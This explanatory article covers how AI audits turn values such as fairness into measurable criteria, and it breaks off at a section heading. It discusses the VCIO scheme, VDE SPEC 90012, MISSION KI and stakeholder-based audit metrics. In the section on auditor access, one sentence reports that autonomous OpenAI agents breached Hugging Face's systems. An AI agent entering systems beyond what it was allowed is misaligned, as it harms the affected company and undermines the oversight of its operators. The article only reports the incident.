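# Turning fairness and ethics into measurable criteria for AI audits

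## What an AI audit is and why abstract values are hard to audit

An AI audit is a systematic check of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated requirements called audit criteria. The system may be a program that sorts job applications, a recommender on a video platform or a large language model. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard, a company's own policy or an ethical code. Some are easy to check. If a rule obliges a bank to keep its records for five years, an auditor can look for the records. Other criteria refer to a value, meaning an abstract property such as fairness, transparency or privacy. Auditors can't measure a value directly, so somebody first has to specify what to observe or calculate in its place. This step is called operationalisation, and it causes much of the difficulty of auditing AI for ethical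 properties.

### Audits, impact assessments and model tests

Definitions of an AI audit differ mainly in how independent the auditor must be. The glossary of the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources includes both internal and external evaluations, provided they determine whether a system meets the requirements of some "normative framework". *AI auditing* (2024) requires that the assessor be operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system and that the result inform consequential judgments about it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) has the strictest definition of the three. Its "criterion audit" requires an outside auditor free of conflicts of interest, public criteria, and publication of at least part of the result. All three definitions involve comparing the system with a stated expectation.

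An impact assessment does not need that comparison. It examines what a system may do, or has already done, to people and society. Its output is open-ended, and Lam and colleagues give the example of a prioritised list of risks, whereas an audit has to end in a determined outcome such as pass or fail. Canada's federal government requires officials who plan to use automated decision systems to complete an online questionnaire about the stakes of the decisions and the vulnerability of the people affected. The questionnaire has no pass or fail result, but the answers establish a level of risk that brings further duties, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* explains.

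A model test is narrower than an audit. The tester runs the model on chosen cases and records how it behaves, for example that it correctly predicts repayment for 91 percent of past loans. That number is not yet an audit finding, because it doesn't show whether 91 percent is enough. An audit may include such tests along with other work, such as interviewing staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or its operator, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. The audits it proposes for leading AI companies include both.

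In practice, people use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI components work together. It compared them with audits in aerospace, where auditors are external, follow a traceable process under a standard, and test at the level where the fault would arise. The AI literature fell well short of this, and about two thirds of the documents proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one.

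### Who audits, and what each auditor can see

The developer's own staff can see the most because they have access to the code, the training data, the logs and the colleagues who made the decisions. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, so Lam and colleagues class internal audits as self-assessment.

A hired firm sees only what its contract allows. Brundage and colleagues list what a company could give it access to: the model's internal computations, versions of the model without safety measures, incident reports, board minutes, and staff interviews. They add that companies usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case that shows how restrictive the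 terms can be. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. Their seven questions were agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Regulators can have legal powers to demand data, interview developers and inspect code. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls an audit that uses such powers a regulatory inspection, and could find few examples when it wrote. Legislatures can also require companies to undergo audits by private auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires these audits every year for the largest platforms.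 It also explains that article 40 gives researchers a separate way to get platform data.

Academics, journalists and civil society groups mostly audit AI systems from outside. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing systems and classified their methods, which included sending automated queries, creating fake user accounts, and recruiting real users to report what they saw. Reading the code was under-used. In *Gender Shades*, a well-known outside audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women most often. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a repeat of the test a year later found that error rates for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percent, so an audit without inside access can still be followed by changes in a product.

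Auditors describe these differences as levels of access. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the raw scores behind an answer, and white-box access exposes the whole model. How much the extra access helps depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. In tests on 1,650 small classifiers, extra queries and a larger auditing network improved estimates of the gap between two groups' average predictions more than access to the internals did. But access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response for the real one. The classifiers had five inputs and learned from synthetic data, so the result applies more to a simple screening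 tool than to a chatbot. Still, it suggests that an outsider with enough queries can measure a disparity well, provided the answers are genuine.

### Why a finding needs a criterion

An auditor with access to a system still needs criteria for judging it. Financial auditors get many of these criteria from published rules, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards. A company prepares its accounts under those rules, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts conform. Accountants disagree over how a rule applies to unusual cases, but they do not have to define "revenue" for each client.

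The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, defines criteria as the "benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter". Without suitable criteria, it warns, "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". In its example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by counting repeat purchases within three months. The two may well reach opposite results.

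Suitable criteria under the standard are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if similarly qualified people using them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Guidance from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. It also includes a test for laws. If two materially different presentations of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under a law, that law is probably too vague to serve as a criterion by itself, and management has to write down how it has applied the law and why.

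"Be fair" fails that test, and so do many legal phrases. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from showing a user ads based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, read the first published audits under the Act and found that Meta's auditors had accepted the user's stated age as reasonable certainty. Under that reading, a twelve-year-old who enters an adult's birth date counts as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or accuracy figure. The auditors applied different rules because they had to supply their own.

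When an auditor lacks suitable criteria for a whole subject, the IAASB standard permits an engagement on the one aspect that has them, though the report may then need to state that it does not cover the rest. An audit of "fairness" might therefore cover only pass rates by sex. Readers who overlook this narrower scope can draw false assurance from the audit, a problem called "audit washing". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of New York City's law on automated hiring tools which suggest that an audit can comply with the law and still assess bias incompletely.

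### The ethics guidelines of 2018 to 2020

Governments, companies and expert groups have tried to state what AI should be like. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) describes a "veritable surge" of ethics principles, most of them less than two years old at the time. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, issued a set in 2019. That year the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI also published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, with seven key requirements and a list of questions for checking whether a system meets them. In June 2019 the Commission began a trial of the list, with two surveys and 50 company interviews, each lasting a day. The group's work from 2019 and 2020 later contributed to the EU's AI Act of 2024 (*Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

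Critics complained that the principles changed little. Stix found few changes in government policy traceable to them, and noted that unclear wording invites different interpretations. For example, she considers the principle that an AI "should not unduly influence human agency" potentially too broad to act on. She was writing about policy, but the same vagueness makes claims hard for auditors to verify. A company can claim to respect human agency, and since nobody has defined undue influence, no evidence could disprove the claim. Two frameworks soon tried to link values to things an auditor can check. Hallensleben and colleagues (2020) broke values down into criteria, indicators and observables (the VCIO scheme), and Brown and colleagues (2021) tied metrics to the interests of the people affected.

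### From value to verdict

Suppose a lender has a policy that its tool for screening loan applications must "not discriminate". Judging whether the tool complies requires a series of decisions.

| Link | Decision to make | One possible choice for the loan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Which abstract property matters | Non-discrimination |
| Definition | What the property means here, and for whom | Men and women get through the screening at similar rates |
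| Metric or indicator | What to calculate or ask, and from which data | Women's pass rate divided by men's, over last year's applications |
| Pass mark | Which result is good enough | 0.80 or higher |
| Combined grade | How to merge this result with others | Take the lowest ratio among those for sex, age and ethnicity |
| Verdict | What the grade entitles anyone to conclude | The tool meets, or does not meet, the lender's policy |

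Each choice can reverse the outcome. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied last year, and the tool let through 500 of the men and 420 of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84, so the tool passes if the threshold is 0.80 and fails if it is 0.90. The result also changes if not discriminating is defined as letting through equal shares of the men and women who would repay. If 600 of the men and 500 of the women would have repaid, and the tool let through 450 and 375 of them, the rate is 75 percent for both sexes and there is no gap. This conflict between fairness formulas has a large literature.

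How the results are combined matters just as much. Suppose the ratio is 0.84 for sex, 0.95 for age and 0.76 for ethnicity. The average is 0.85, which would pass comfortably, but under the rule in the table the grade is 0.76, the lowest of the three, and the tool fails. Even a pass would not settle whether the tool is lawful, because a court may define discrimination differently from the lender's policy.

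None of these choices is a technical error, but a reader who sees only the word "pass" cannot tell what they were. That is a good reason for ICAEW's guidance to require that the intended users of an assurance report have access to its criteria.

### Process indicators and outcome metrics

The third link in the chain offers two different kinds of evidence. A process indicator checks what an organisation did, such as whether the lender tested its tool for differences between men and women before launch, who signed off the result, and how it handles complaints. An outcome metric measures how the system behaves, as the ratio of 0.84 does. A process indicator can also be a number, such as the percentage of staff who have completed anti-bias training.

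Testing and good outcomes don't always go together. A lender may test its tool, find a ratio of 0.60, file the report and launch anyway. It will still pass a checklist that covers only whether testing took place. Another lender may never test its tool but happen to have a ratio of 0.95 this quarter. That outcome is good, but if the next update ruins it, no one there will notice.

Conventional auditing tends to focus on process. The accounting firms that carried out the first Digital Services Act audits followed the ISAE 3000 standard, inspecting documents, questioning managers and watching or repeating procedures. Solarova and colleagues argue that these techniques suit a ledger, where a control keeps working until someone changes it, much better than a constantly retrained recommender. The Act requires platforms to let users change how a recommender selects content for them. Meta's auditors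 confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the setting, which is closer to measuring an outcome, but they did not report the size of the effect. TikTok's auditors said they could not obtain enough evidence to judge the effect over the whole audit period.

A feature can also be present but work incorrectly. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether the platform offers explanations would have missed this error.

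There are still reasons to use process evidence. Lam and colleagues designed their audits for New York City's hiring law so that the company does the testing and the auditor examines the quality of its procedures and documents. This is cheaper on a large scale, and they argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to the work to judge its rigour. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. Under their arrangement, the published report may well include an outcome metric, but the auditor has checked how the company produced the number, not measured the system.

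## Breaking a value down into criteria, indicators and observables

The VCIO scheme turns a value like "justice" into questions that an auditor can answer from evidence. It comes from *From Principles to Practice*, a 2020 report by Hallensleben and colleagues in the AI Ethics Impact Group, which included philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and social scientists. Two German organisations led the group: VDE, an electrical and information technology association that also writes standards and tests products, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. By then, organisations had published well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, most of which named the same few values. The group complained that watchdogs and regulators could not check whether anyone followed them.

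### The four levels

At the top level are values, general concerns that should guide action, such as justice or sustainability. Below them are criteria, which define what counts as fulfilling or violating a value. Assessors usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so the next level consists of indicators, which are signs they can monitor. In the group's tables for AI, each indicator is a question, and the observables at the bottom level are its possible answers, ranked from best to worst. A criterion typically needs several indicators, and one indicator can serve several criteria.

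The report illustrates the scheme with a lake, an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, who belonged to the group. Everyone may agree that people should use the lake sustainably, and that this means looking after its water quality. But people who drink the water will judge its quality by whether it is fit to drink, while people who fish will judge it by whether it supports the food chain that the fish depend on. Both criteria are reasonable readings of the same value, and the phosphate level is an indicator for both, although a low level suits the drinkers better than the fish.

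A chemist can measure the phosphate in a lake very precisely without settling whether the water is good. Listing only "phosphate level" and a target in a standard would decide that question in favour of one side, and a reader who saw only the target might never learn that people disagreed about it.

### One branch of the justice table

The AI Ethics Impact Group developed tables for three values: transparency, accountability and justice. It chose "justice" over "fairness" because people mostly use "fairness" for an algorithm's results, and the group also wanted to cover matters such as whether affected people have a say. The justice table has five criteria and 18 indicators.

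One of the five criteria is the detection and prevention of biases. One of its indicators is whether the organisation runs simulations to identify possible biases before introducing the system. The possible answers, from best to worst, are that it runs simulations designed for the specific use case, that it runs only general robustness simulations, and that it runs none.

The lender would qualify for the best answer if it tested its loan-screening tool with invented applications for its own loans, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. If it only checked that small errors in the input did not disrupt the tool, it would qualify for the middle answer. An assessor can tell which answer is right by asking for the simulation files, but the grade does not depend on what the simulations found.

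Most of the table consists of process indicators like this one. The odd exception is the question of whether anyone has analysed the training data for potential biases, for which the best answer is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". These are statistical definitions of fairness, and a system can rarely satisfy all of them at once. They also describe a result, while the question is about whether the analysis was done, so an assessor would not know how to grade a lender that analysed its data thoroughly and found a disparity.

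The indicator on who can use the system has a different problem. Its best answer is unrestricted access. The other two are access restricted by protected categories, such as gender or race, and access restricted by something correlated with those categories. A hospital that lets only trained staff use a diagnostic tool has no obvious answer. The group called its tables work in progress, neither comprehensive nor detailed enough for direct use.

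### Why no level follows from the one above

The report's central claim is that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. On its account, choosing a value is a normative decision, meaning a decision about what ought to matter, and so is choosing the criteria, indicators and observables.

In the loan example, a lender could be committed to justice and still reject bias detection as the main criterion, because it believes justice in lending means offering credit in districts that banks have neglected. It could accept the criterion but reject simulations as an indicator, because it would rather monitor real decisions. Or it could accept simulations but draw the line between the best and the middle answer somewhere else. The lender would not be contradicting itself in any of these cases. Others may have good arguments against its choices, but they can't refute them by logic alone.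 The group therefore wants the people concerned to negotiate each level in detail, with technical and scientific advice. It also admits that the choice of indicators depends partly on which data happen to be available. Hubig calls all this "indicator politics".

The group describes indicators as necessary conditions for meeting a criterion, so failing one proves that the criterion is unmet, but passing one does not prove that it is met. For example, a lender may run the simulations needed to detect bias and still miss the bias that matters. A full set of top answers therefore means only that the assessor found none of the failures on the list, which is less than most readers would take from a high grade for justice.

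### When values conflict

Values can also conflict. For example, a company that discloses more about its data may be less able to protect privacy. The AI Ethics Impact Group expects regulators to rank the values for each context of use, perhaps in negotiation with everyone affected. Users can also settle conflicts by their own preferences, for instance by demanding more than the regulator's minimum.

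The report offers two strategies for ranking values. The bottom-up strategy starts with the urgency of the problem and gives priority to whatever would make further action difficult if left unsolved. The report links this to Aristotle's idea of equity, which concerns when it is right to depart from a value in a particular case. The top-down strategy gives priority to values that matter beyond the present situation. The report names two kinds of these. Option values concern how much freedom of action people will have later, and legacy values concern whether people will still be able to evaluate their own decisions and those of the technology.

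Suppose the lender could make its tool more reliable by storing every applicant's bank transactions indefinitely. On the bottom-up strategy, reliability might take priority if the tool's errors had brought lending almost to a halt. On the top-down strategy, there is a strong case for putting privacy first, because applicants cannot take their records back once they are leaked. But a family that loses a house because of an unreliable tool has also lost options. The strategies give the parties something definite to argue about, but the parties still have to decide which value takes priority.

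### What an auditor can still call objective

A VCIO table can still support consistent auditing and so meet the ISAE 3000 standard's requirement that criteria be reliable. Two auditors who read the same files should be able to agree on whether the lender ran simulations for its own loans. They may agree less often where the wording is loose, as in the justice table's answer "only limited assessment".

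No procedure can prove that the table is the correct translation of justice. An audit standard can be objective in the sense that different people apply it in the same way, but it can't be free of value judgments, so it matters who made those judgments and when. If the audited company chooses its indicators after seeing its own results, the grades mean very little, however carefully the auditor assigns them. It is much better if somebody else consults the people affected, finalizes the table before the results are known, and publishes it with the reasons for its contents.

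### Letter grades in the 2022 standard

In *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) developed the scheme into a standard that VDE published as VDE SPEC 90012. It covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each indicator is graded on a scale from A, the best, to G, though many indicators skip some letters. The standard describes a product without setting minimum requirements or accounting for the product's risk. Companies, users or governments can decide which grades to demand.

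The new list of values also involved a choice that nobody could have deduced. In 2020 the group proposed environmental sustainability as a separate value, but the 2022 standard makes it a criterion under fairness. As a result, a developer's electricity supply now affects its product's fairness grade.

The standard's development also fell somewhat short of the broad negotiation the 2020 report had called for. VDE's rules for this kind of document do not require all potential stakeholders to take part, and VDE published no draft. Of the 17 experts listed as involved, ten worked for BASF, Siemens, SAP or the testing firm TÜV Süd. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes.

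Seven indicators, numbered F1.1 to F1.7, make up the criterion "assuring fairness during development".

| Indicator | What the assessor checks | What earns an A | Weakest answer above G |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1.1 | Whether the developer considered everyone the system affects | It considered direct users, others whom the deployment affects, and the wider social setting | It considered direct users only |
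| F1.2 | Whether it defined the target groups, for example by age, income or place of residence | It identified all of them, justified the selection and included groups that arise from misuse | It identified some of them |
| F1.3 | Whether any of these people are marginalised, and what risks follow | It researched all marginalised groups, detailed the risks and involved the groups in development | It researched which marginalised groups the system affects |
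| F1.4 | Whether it committed itself to a definition of fairness | It wrote the definition with the groups concerned, validates it throughout the system's life and explains it publicly | It has a definition |
| F1.5 | Whether it has metrics for fairness | It has several that fit the definition, developed them with the groups concerned and documents them publicly | It has one metric |
| F1.6 | Whether it analysed the data for harmful biases | It published which data it assessed and how, what it did about biases, and why that was reasonable given its metric | It looked for the most common and easily found biases |
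| F1.7 | Whether it dealt with trade-offs between fairness and other aims, such as performance | It identified and balanced them with the groups concerned, who can read the documentation | It identified and documented them |

The order of the questions is sensible, because the definition of fairness in F1.4 has to take account of the groups identified in F1.2 and F1.3, and the metrics in F1.5 have to fit that definition. A developer that ignores the definition and picks whichever metric makes its product look best gets at most a D for F1.5. The wording is less careful in F1.2, where an A requires the developer to include target groups arising from "reasonably unforeseen misuses". "Unforeseen" is presumably a mistake for "foreseeable", since a developer can't list the groups affected by a misuse it didn't foresee.

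F1.5 is the indicator closest to what most people would expect from a fairness audit. A developer with one metric gets an E, and a developer with several gets a D. For a C, the metrics must align completely with the definition of fairness throughout the system's life. For a B, the developer must also have worked them out with the target group and marginalised users. An A requires public documentation as well. The grades depend on how the developer chose or handled its metrics, not on what the metrics show.

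So a lender could develop its metrics with groups representing loan applicants, publish them, find that women pass the screening at 60 percent of the rate for men, and still receive an A. An A requires the developer to make its metrics transparent to the public, but does not clearly require it to publish the scores. The answers to the other six indicators don't depend on the size of a disparity either.

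This is defensible, because a developer that does not measure disparities is unlikely to correct them, and people who helped choose the metrics will probably ask to see the scores. But the 2020 report warned that looking only at processes invites "fig leaf behaviour" from vendors, especially large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. It recommended combining requirements for the process with requirements for the system. The 2022 standard moved away from this on fairness. The earlier justice table had at least one answer, though a confused one, that required statistical parity, while F1.1 to F1.7 have none.

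### Why renewable energy gets percentages

Of the twelve indicators under fairness, only F3.1 has numerical levels. It concerns the share of renewable energy in the power supply of the data centres or servers used to develop the system.

| Grade | Share of renewable energy |
|---|---|
| A | At least 99 percent, in climate-positive data centres |
| B | At least 99 percent |
| C | At least 80 percent |
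| D | At least 60 percent |
| E | At least 40 percent |
| F | At least 20 percent |
| G | Less than 20 percent |

The next indicator in the standard suggests that measurability alone does not explain why environmental effects and fairness are graded differently. F3.2 concerns the energy consumed in training the system, which is measurable, yet its grades depend only on whether and when the developer published a report. An A requires a report with estimates by the time of launch and an update with actual figures afterwards, regardless of how much energy training used.

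The likely reason is that Hauschke and Hildebrandt wanted grades that apply to any product in any setting. A share of renewable energy means roughly the same for a translation program as for a medical scanner. It always lies between 0 and 100 percent, and people who want sustainable products agree that more is better. A limit in kilowatt-hours would be hard to set without knowing what the system does, since a reasonable amount for one product would be wasteful for another. Fairness depends even more on the setting. Grading a disparity requires first deciding which groups to compare, whether to look at selection rates or errors, and how large a gap is acceptable for that use. The standard leaves those decisions to the developer, so the assessor can grade only how the developer made them.

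Documents and procedures are therefore easy to grade in a general standard because they either exist or do not, and so are the few quantities that mean the same everywhere. These may not be what matters most. The numbers in F3.1 are also as much a matter of choice as the words in F1.5. Sustainability does not imply that the steps should fall at 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. A developer can count as climate-positive by using carbon offsets, which some environmentalists would dispute. The indicator covers only the servers used for development, so the electricity that a popular system consumes in daily use does not affect the grade.

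### Adding principles between values and criteria

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology extended the scheme in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025). Hillerbrand had also worked on the 2020 report. Their version, VPCIO, adds a level of principles between values and criteria. They treat a value as a desirable state, something good, and a principle as a norm about how to act, something right. For example, well-being is a value, and "enhance people's autonomy" is a principle.

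They give three reasons for adding principles between values and criteria. First, values are too vague to guide action, so principles provide an intermediate step towards criteria. Second, the well-known AI ethics guidelines already consist mostly of principles. Third, many of those principles recur across guidelines, so a model that includes them is more likely to be accepted.

The change led them to rearrange the scheme. They have only three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, which were values in the 2022 standard, became principles. Some principles serve two values. Transparency, for example, serves both justice and understanding. Under the principle of enhancing autonomy, one criterion is that the system enhances human decision-making, and one indicator is the question of whether the system encourages the user to make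 decisions. The best answer is that it fully supports autonomous decision-making.

That answer is still quite abstract, and Martin and colleagues spell it out for their main case, a robot that searches for radiological hazards so that emergency workers do not have to enter the danger zone first. The robot's operator should receive all the relevant information and not be steered towards any option. Rejecting the robot's suggestions should be as easy as accepting them. An assessor could check each of these points in a trial, but could not check "fully supports autonomous decision-making" on its own.

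The second case is a program that swaps faces in pictures for entertainment. The researchers used it to test how much of a model built for the robot would carry over to a very different product. They applied the principle of non-discrimination to both, using the criterion "assuring fairness during development" and its indicators from the 2022 standard, but they had to adapt the consequence of a poor grade. In one imagined scenario, the robot detects people of colour with a probability of 50 percent and other people with 95 percent. Because lives may depend on detection, the researchers argue that this failure should lower the grade for justice as a whole. In the other scenario, the program produces worse pictures when one face belongs to a person of colour and the other to a white person. They consider it defensible to let other results offset this failure, provided users can see the low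 grade for non-discrimination.

The minimum grade may need adapting too. One indicator in the 2022 standard covers measures against attacks on the system, and a D means the developer has only partly defined them. Martin and colleagues argue that a D should already count as a failure for the robot. People affected by the same system can also need to understand different things. The operator has to understand the robot's results in detail, while a civilian in the danger zone mainly needs to know what the robot is for. The researchers suggest either writing separate observables for each group or carrying forward only the lowest grade.

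Both scenarios are thought experiments, so they show that the same questions make sense for two products, but not that different assessors would give the same answers. They also expose a weakness in the borrowed indicators. Martin and colleagues assume that a gap between detection rates of 50 and 95 percent would make an indicator fail, but none of F1.1 to F1.7, as worded in the 2022 standard, depends on detection rates. A developer that had measured this gap with well-chosen metrics, and published the metrics, could get an A for F1.5. For the gap to count as a failure, the researchers would need to add an indicator for the outcome itself.

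### A German standard for low-risk AI

In November 2025 the scheme became part of a government-funded standard from MISSION KI (KI is the German abbreviation for AI), a federal initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025 under acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering. According to acatech's *MISSION KI* page, the whole initiative, which also included AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern, had 32 million euros in funding. VDE wrote the standard with the accounting firm PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and two specialist AI testing organisations, according to its *Verifiable AI quality* (2025).

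The standard is voluntary and covers AI systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU's AI Act, which at most have to meet transparency requirements under that law. It is meant for start-ups and smaller companies that might want to show customers, investors or public buyers that their product is sound. According to the *MISSION KI* entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the standard divides quality into six dimensions: transparency, reliability, non-discrimination, data management and protection, human oversight and control, and resistance to AI-specific attacks.

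The six dimensions replace values in the scheme, and the levels below them are again criteria, indicators and observables. VDE SPEC 90012 was one of three main sources for the catalogue of questions. The criteria for non-discrimination are avoiding unjustified distortions, accessibility, and stakeholder participation. None of the dimensions covers the environment, so renewable energy, which counted towards fairness in 2022, is no longer included.

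The company first describes the system, its purpose and the setting in which it operates. It then carries out a protection needs analysis to establish how much harm could follow if the system failed to work as intended, and so how important each requirement is for this use. It typically rates the need as high, moderate or low. For a program that distributes electricity across a grid, transparency matters a great deal because operators and authorities must be able to check the program's decisions, but non-discrimination matters little because those decisions rest on technical parameters. The company can leave out some dimensions entirely under defined conditions, but it must always assess reliability.

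After that it answers the questions in the catalogue with grades from A to D, where D means the system does not meet the requirement. The standard encourages supporting each grade with technical tests and documents. The system passes if its grades are high enough for its protection needs, and a high need requires an A. The test report applies only to the version assessed. It becomes invalid if the system's purpose changes, the company modifies the system significantly, or outside conditions shift, for instance because new data no longer resemble the old.

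The protection needs analysis adds what VDE SPEC 90012 deliberately left out, the setting in which people use the system and a minimum grade that depends on that setting, which makes a verdict possible. But the company conducts the analysis itself and external validation is optional, so in Lam and colleagues' terms this is a self-assessment. A company that rates its need for non-discrimination as low also lowers the grade it must reach. The OECD entry describes the result only as a plausibility check. A pass indicates that the documented measures seem appropriate to the needs, but the standard does not quantify the remaining risk.

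There is little evidence so far that the standard is being used. In January 2026 the OECD's entry listed no use cases. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (February 2026), a web page, advertises help with assessments, from a first workshop to joint documentation of the results, but gives no number of customers. VDE is selling support for a standard it helped to write, which is common among standards bodies but doesn't replace an outside check. DFKI, a German AI research centre, has been testing methods for trustworthy AI in five areas of medicine and healthcare, including skin cancer detection and ambulance planning. Such trials may help to improve the test methods, but they are weaker evidence about the standard's intended users, because software that diagnoses cancer would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act.

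## Linking metrics to the interests of the people affected

An auditor can also start with the people a system affects and then decide what to measure. *The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) proposes an instrument for doing this. Shea Brown worked in physics and astronomy at the University of Iowa, where Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan were philosophers, and all three were also part of the consultancy BABL AI. In *Algorithm Auditing Framework*, a post on the firm's website, Brown (2021) recalls that when they first faced the prospect of doing an audit three years earlier, they found no framework they could put into practice, so they devised one.

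"The Algorithm Audit: Scoring the Algorithms That Score Us" defines an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders, which also identifies the features or situations that cause the impact. A stakeholder is anyone the algorithm's use could affect. The audit focuses on harm because that is what regulators mainly want to find and limit.

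### Purpose, context and interests

The auditor first decides what the audit is for. A regulator may want to know whether a bank's lending algorithm meets legal standards. A vendor or buyer may want to control ethical and reputational risks. Members of the public may want a general ethical assessment before they vote, invest or deal with a company.

Next, the auditor describes the context: who deploys the algorithm and why, whether a human makes the final decision, how often the developer updates it, and how well the training data represent the people it will be applied to. Brown and colleagues consider this one of the most neglected parts of earlier proposals. A loan tool may do harm because of biased training data, but it may do more through the way a loan officer uses its risk score. If one lender automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff and another has an officer read each file,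 audits of the same tool could reach opposite results.

In the third step, the auditor lists every stakeholder interest that the algorithm might plausibly affect, and assesses the size of the effect later. The paper's main example is a fictitious program that grades essays in an English class. Its stakeholders are the students, their parents, the teachers, the school or university, the vendor, the regulator and society at large. The auditor needs to split some groups, because the same algorithm can affect people in the same role very differently. For instance, a digital passport system may cause particular trouble for users who wear a hijab.

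### The thirteen metrics

The auditor then examines the algorithm, including how data reach it and how people use its output. The thirteen metrics are ethically important features of this whole system. Brown and colleagues group them into five categories. The last column here also separates quantities from judgements, which Brown and colleagues do not do.

| Category | Metric | What the auditor assesses | Quantity or judgement |
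|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Societal bias | Whether the algorithm systematically favours or disadvantages a group in a way that reflects a bias in society | Both: the gap is a quantity, its origin a judgement |
| Bias | Statistical bias | How far its predictions differ from the true values | Quantity |
| Effectiveness | Accuracy | How often it is right, and whether it performs as promised | Quantity |
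| Effectiveness | Stability and repeatability | Whether the output stays the same at another time or after irrelevant changes to the input | Quantity |
| Effectiveness | Efficiency of data use | Whether it uses irrelevant data, and whether a simpler algorithm would do | Both: tests can compare algorithms, but relevance is a judgement |
| Transparency | Transparency of architecture | How well stakeholders know, or could know, its structure | Judgement |
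| Transparency | Explainability | How well anyone can know why it gave a particular output | Judgement |
| Transparency | Transparency of use | Whether people know that an algorithm is in use | Judgement, though a survey could measure it |
| Transparency | Transparency of data use and collection | Whether people know what data it collects, for how long and for what purpose | Judgement, though a survey could measure it |
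| Direct impacts | Potential for misuse and abuse | Whether someone could use it to violate rights or do other damage | Judgement |
| Direct impacts | Infringement of legal rights | Whether using it at all violates someone's rights | Judgement |
| Security and access | Security and access in use | Who can use it, inside and outside the organisation | Judgement based on documents and tests |
| Security and access | Data security and access | How secure its data are, including its inferences about people | Judgement based on documents and tests |

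Only three of the thirteen metrics are clearly quantities, and even these depend on judgement. Measuring accuracy and statistical bias requires a true value for comparison, but the "true" mark for an essay, for example, is another reader's opinion.

The auditor can report a score as a narrative, a number from 1 to 5, or a rating of bad, indifferent or good. Brown and colleagues consider the narrative most informative. All three need a standard rubric, which the paper doesn't provide. Without one, two auditors may agree that students don't know how long the vendor keeps their essays, yet one may give transparency a 1 and the other a 3.

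### Keeping the scores separate from the interests

Ideally, the auditor scores each metric without considering the other metrics or anyone's interests. For societal bias, this means testing whether the essay program gives some group systematically lower marks, and recording the result whether or not it threatens anyone's interests. The auditor separately judges how relevant each metric is to each interest. As far as possible, that judgement should rest on the context alone, not the test results.

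Some of the reasons for this separation are practical. Teams can work independently, and an auditor can reuse part of the analysis when another school buys the same program. The separation may also expose circular reasoning or a fault counted twice. Without it, an auditor who knows that the program did badly on bias might be tempted to decide that bias matters little in this case. Brown (2021) adds in *The Algorithm Audit*, a blog post summarising the paper, that the separation forces the auditor to consider each stakeholder explicitly.

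Brown and colleagues admit that the two metrics under "direct impacts" are exceptions to the rule. An auditor cannot judge a program's potential for abuse without asking who might suffer and imagining uses beyond the stated one. Brown and colleagues keep the category because it catches some of the most blatantly harmful algorithms, such as certain autonomous weapons.

The separation is incomplete elsewhere too. An auditor has to decide which groups to compare before testing for societal bias, and that depends on who has something at stake. Transparency of data use concerns what stakeholders know, but students may know much less than their school. The two bias metrics also overlap, because training data that leave out poorer people can worsen both scores.

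### The relevancy matrix

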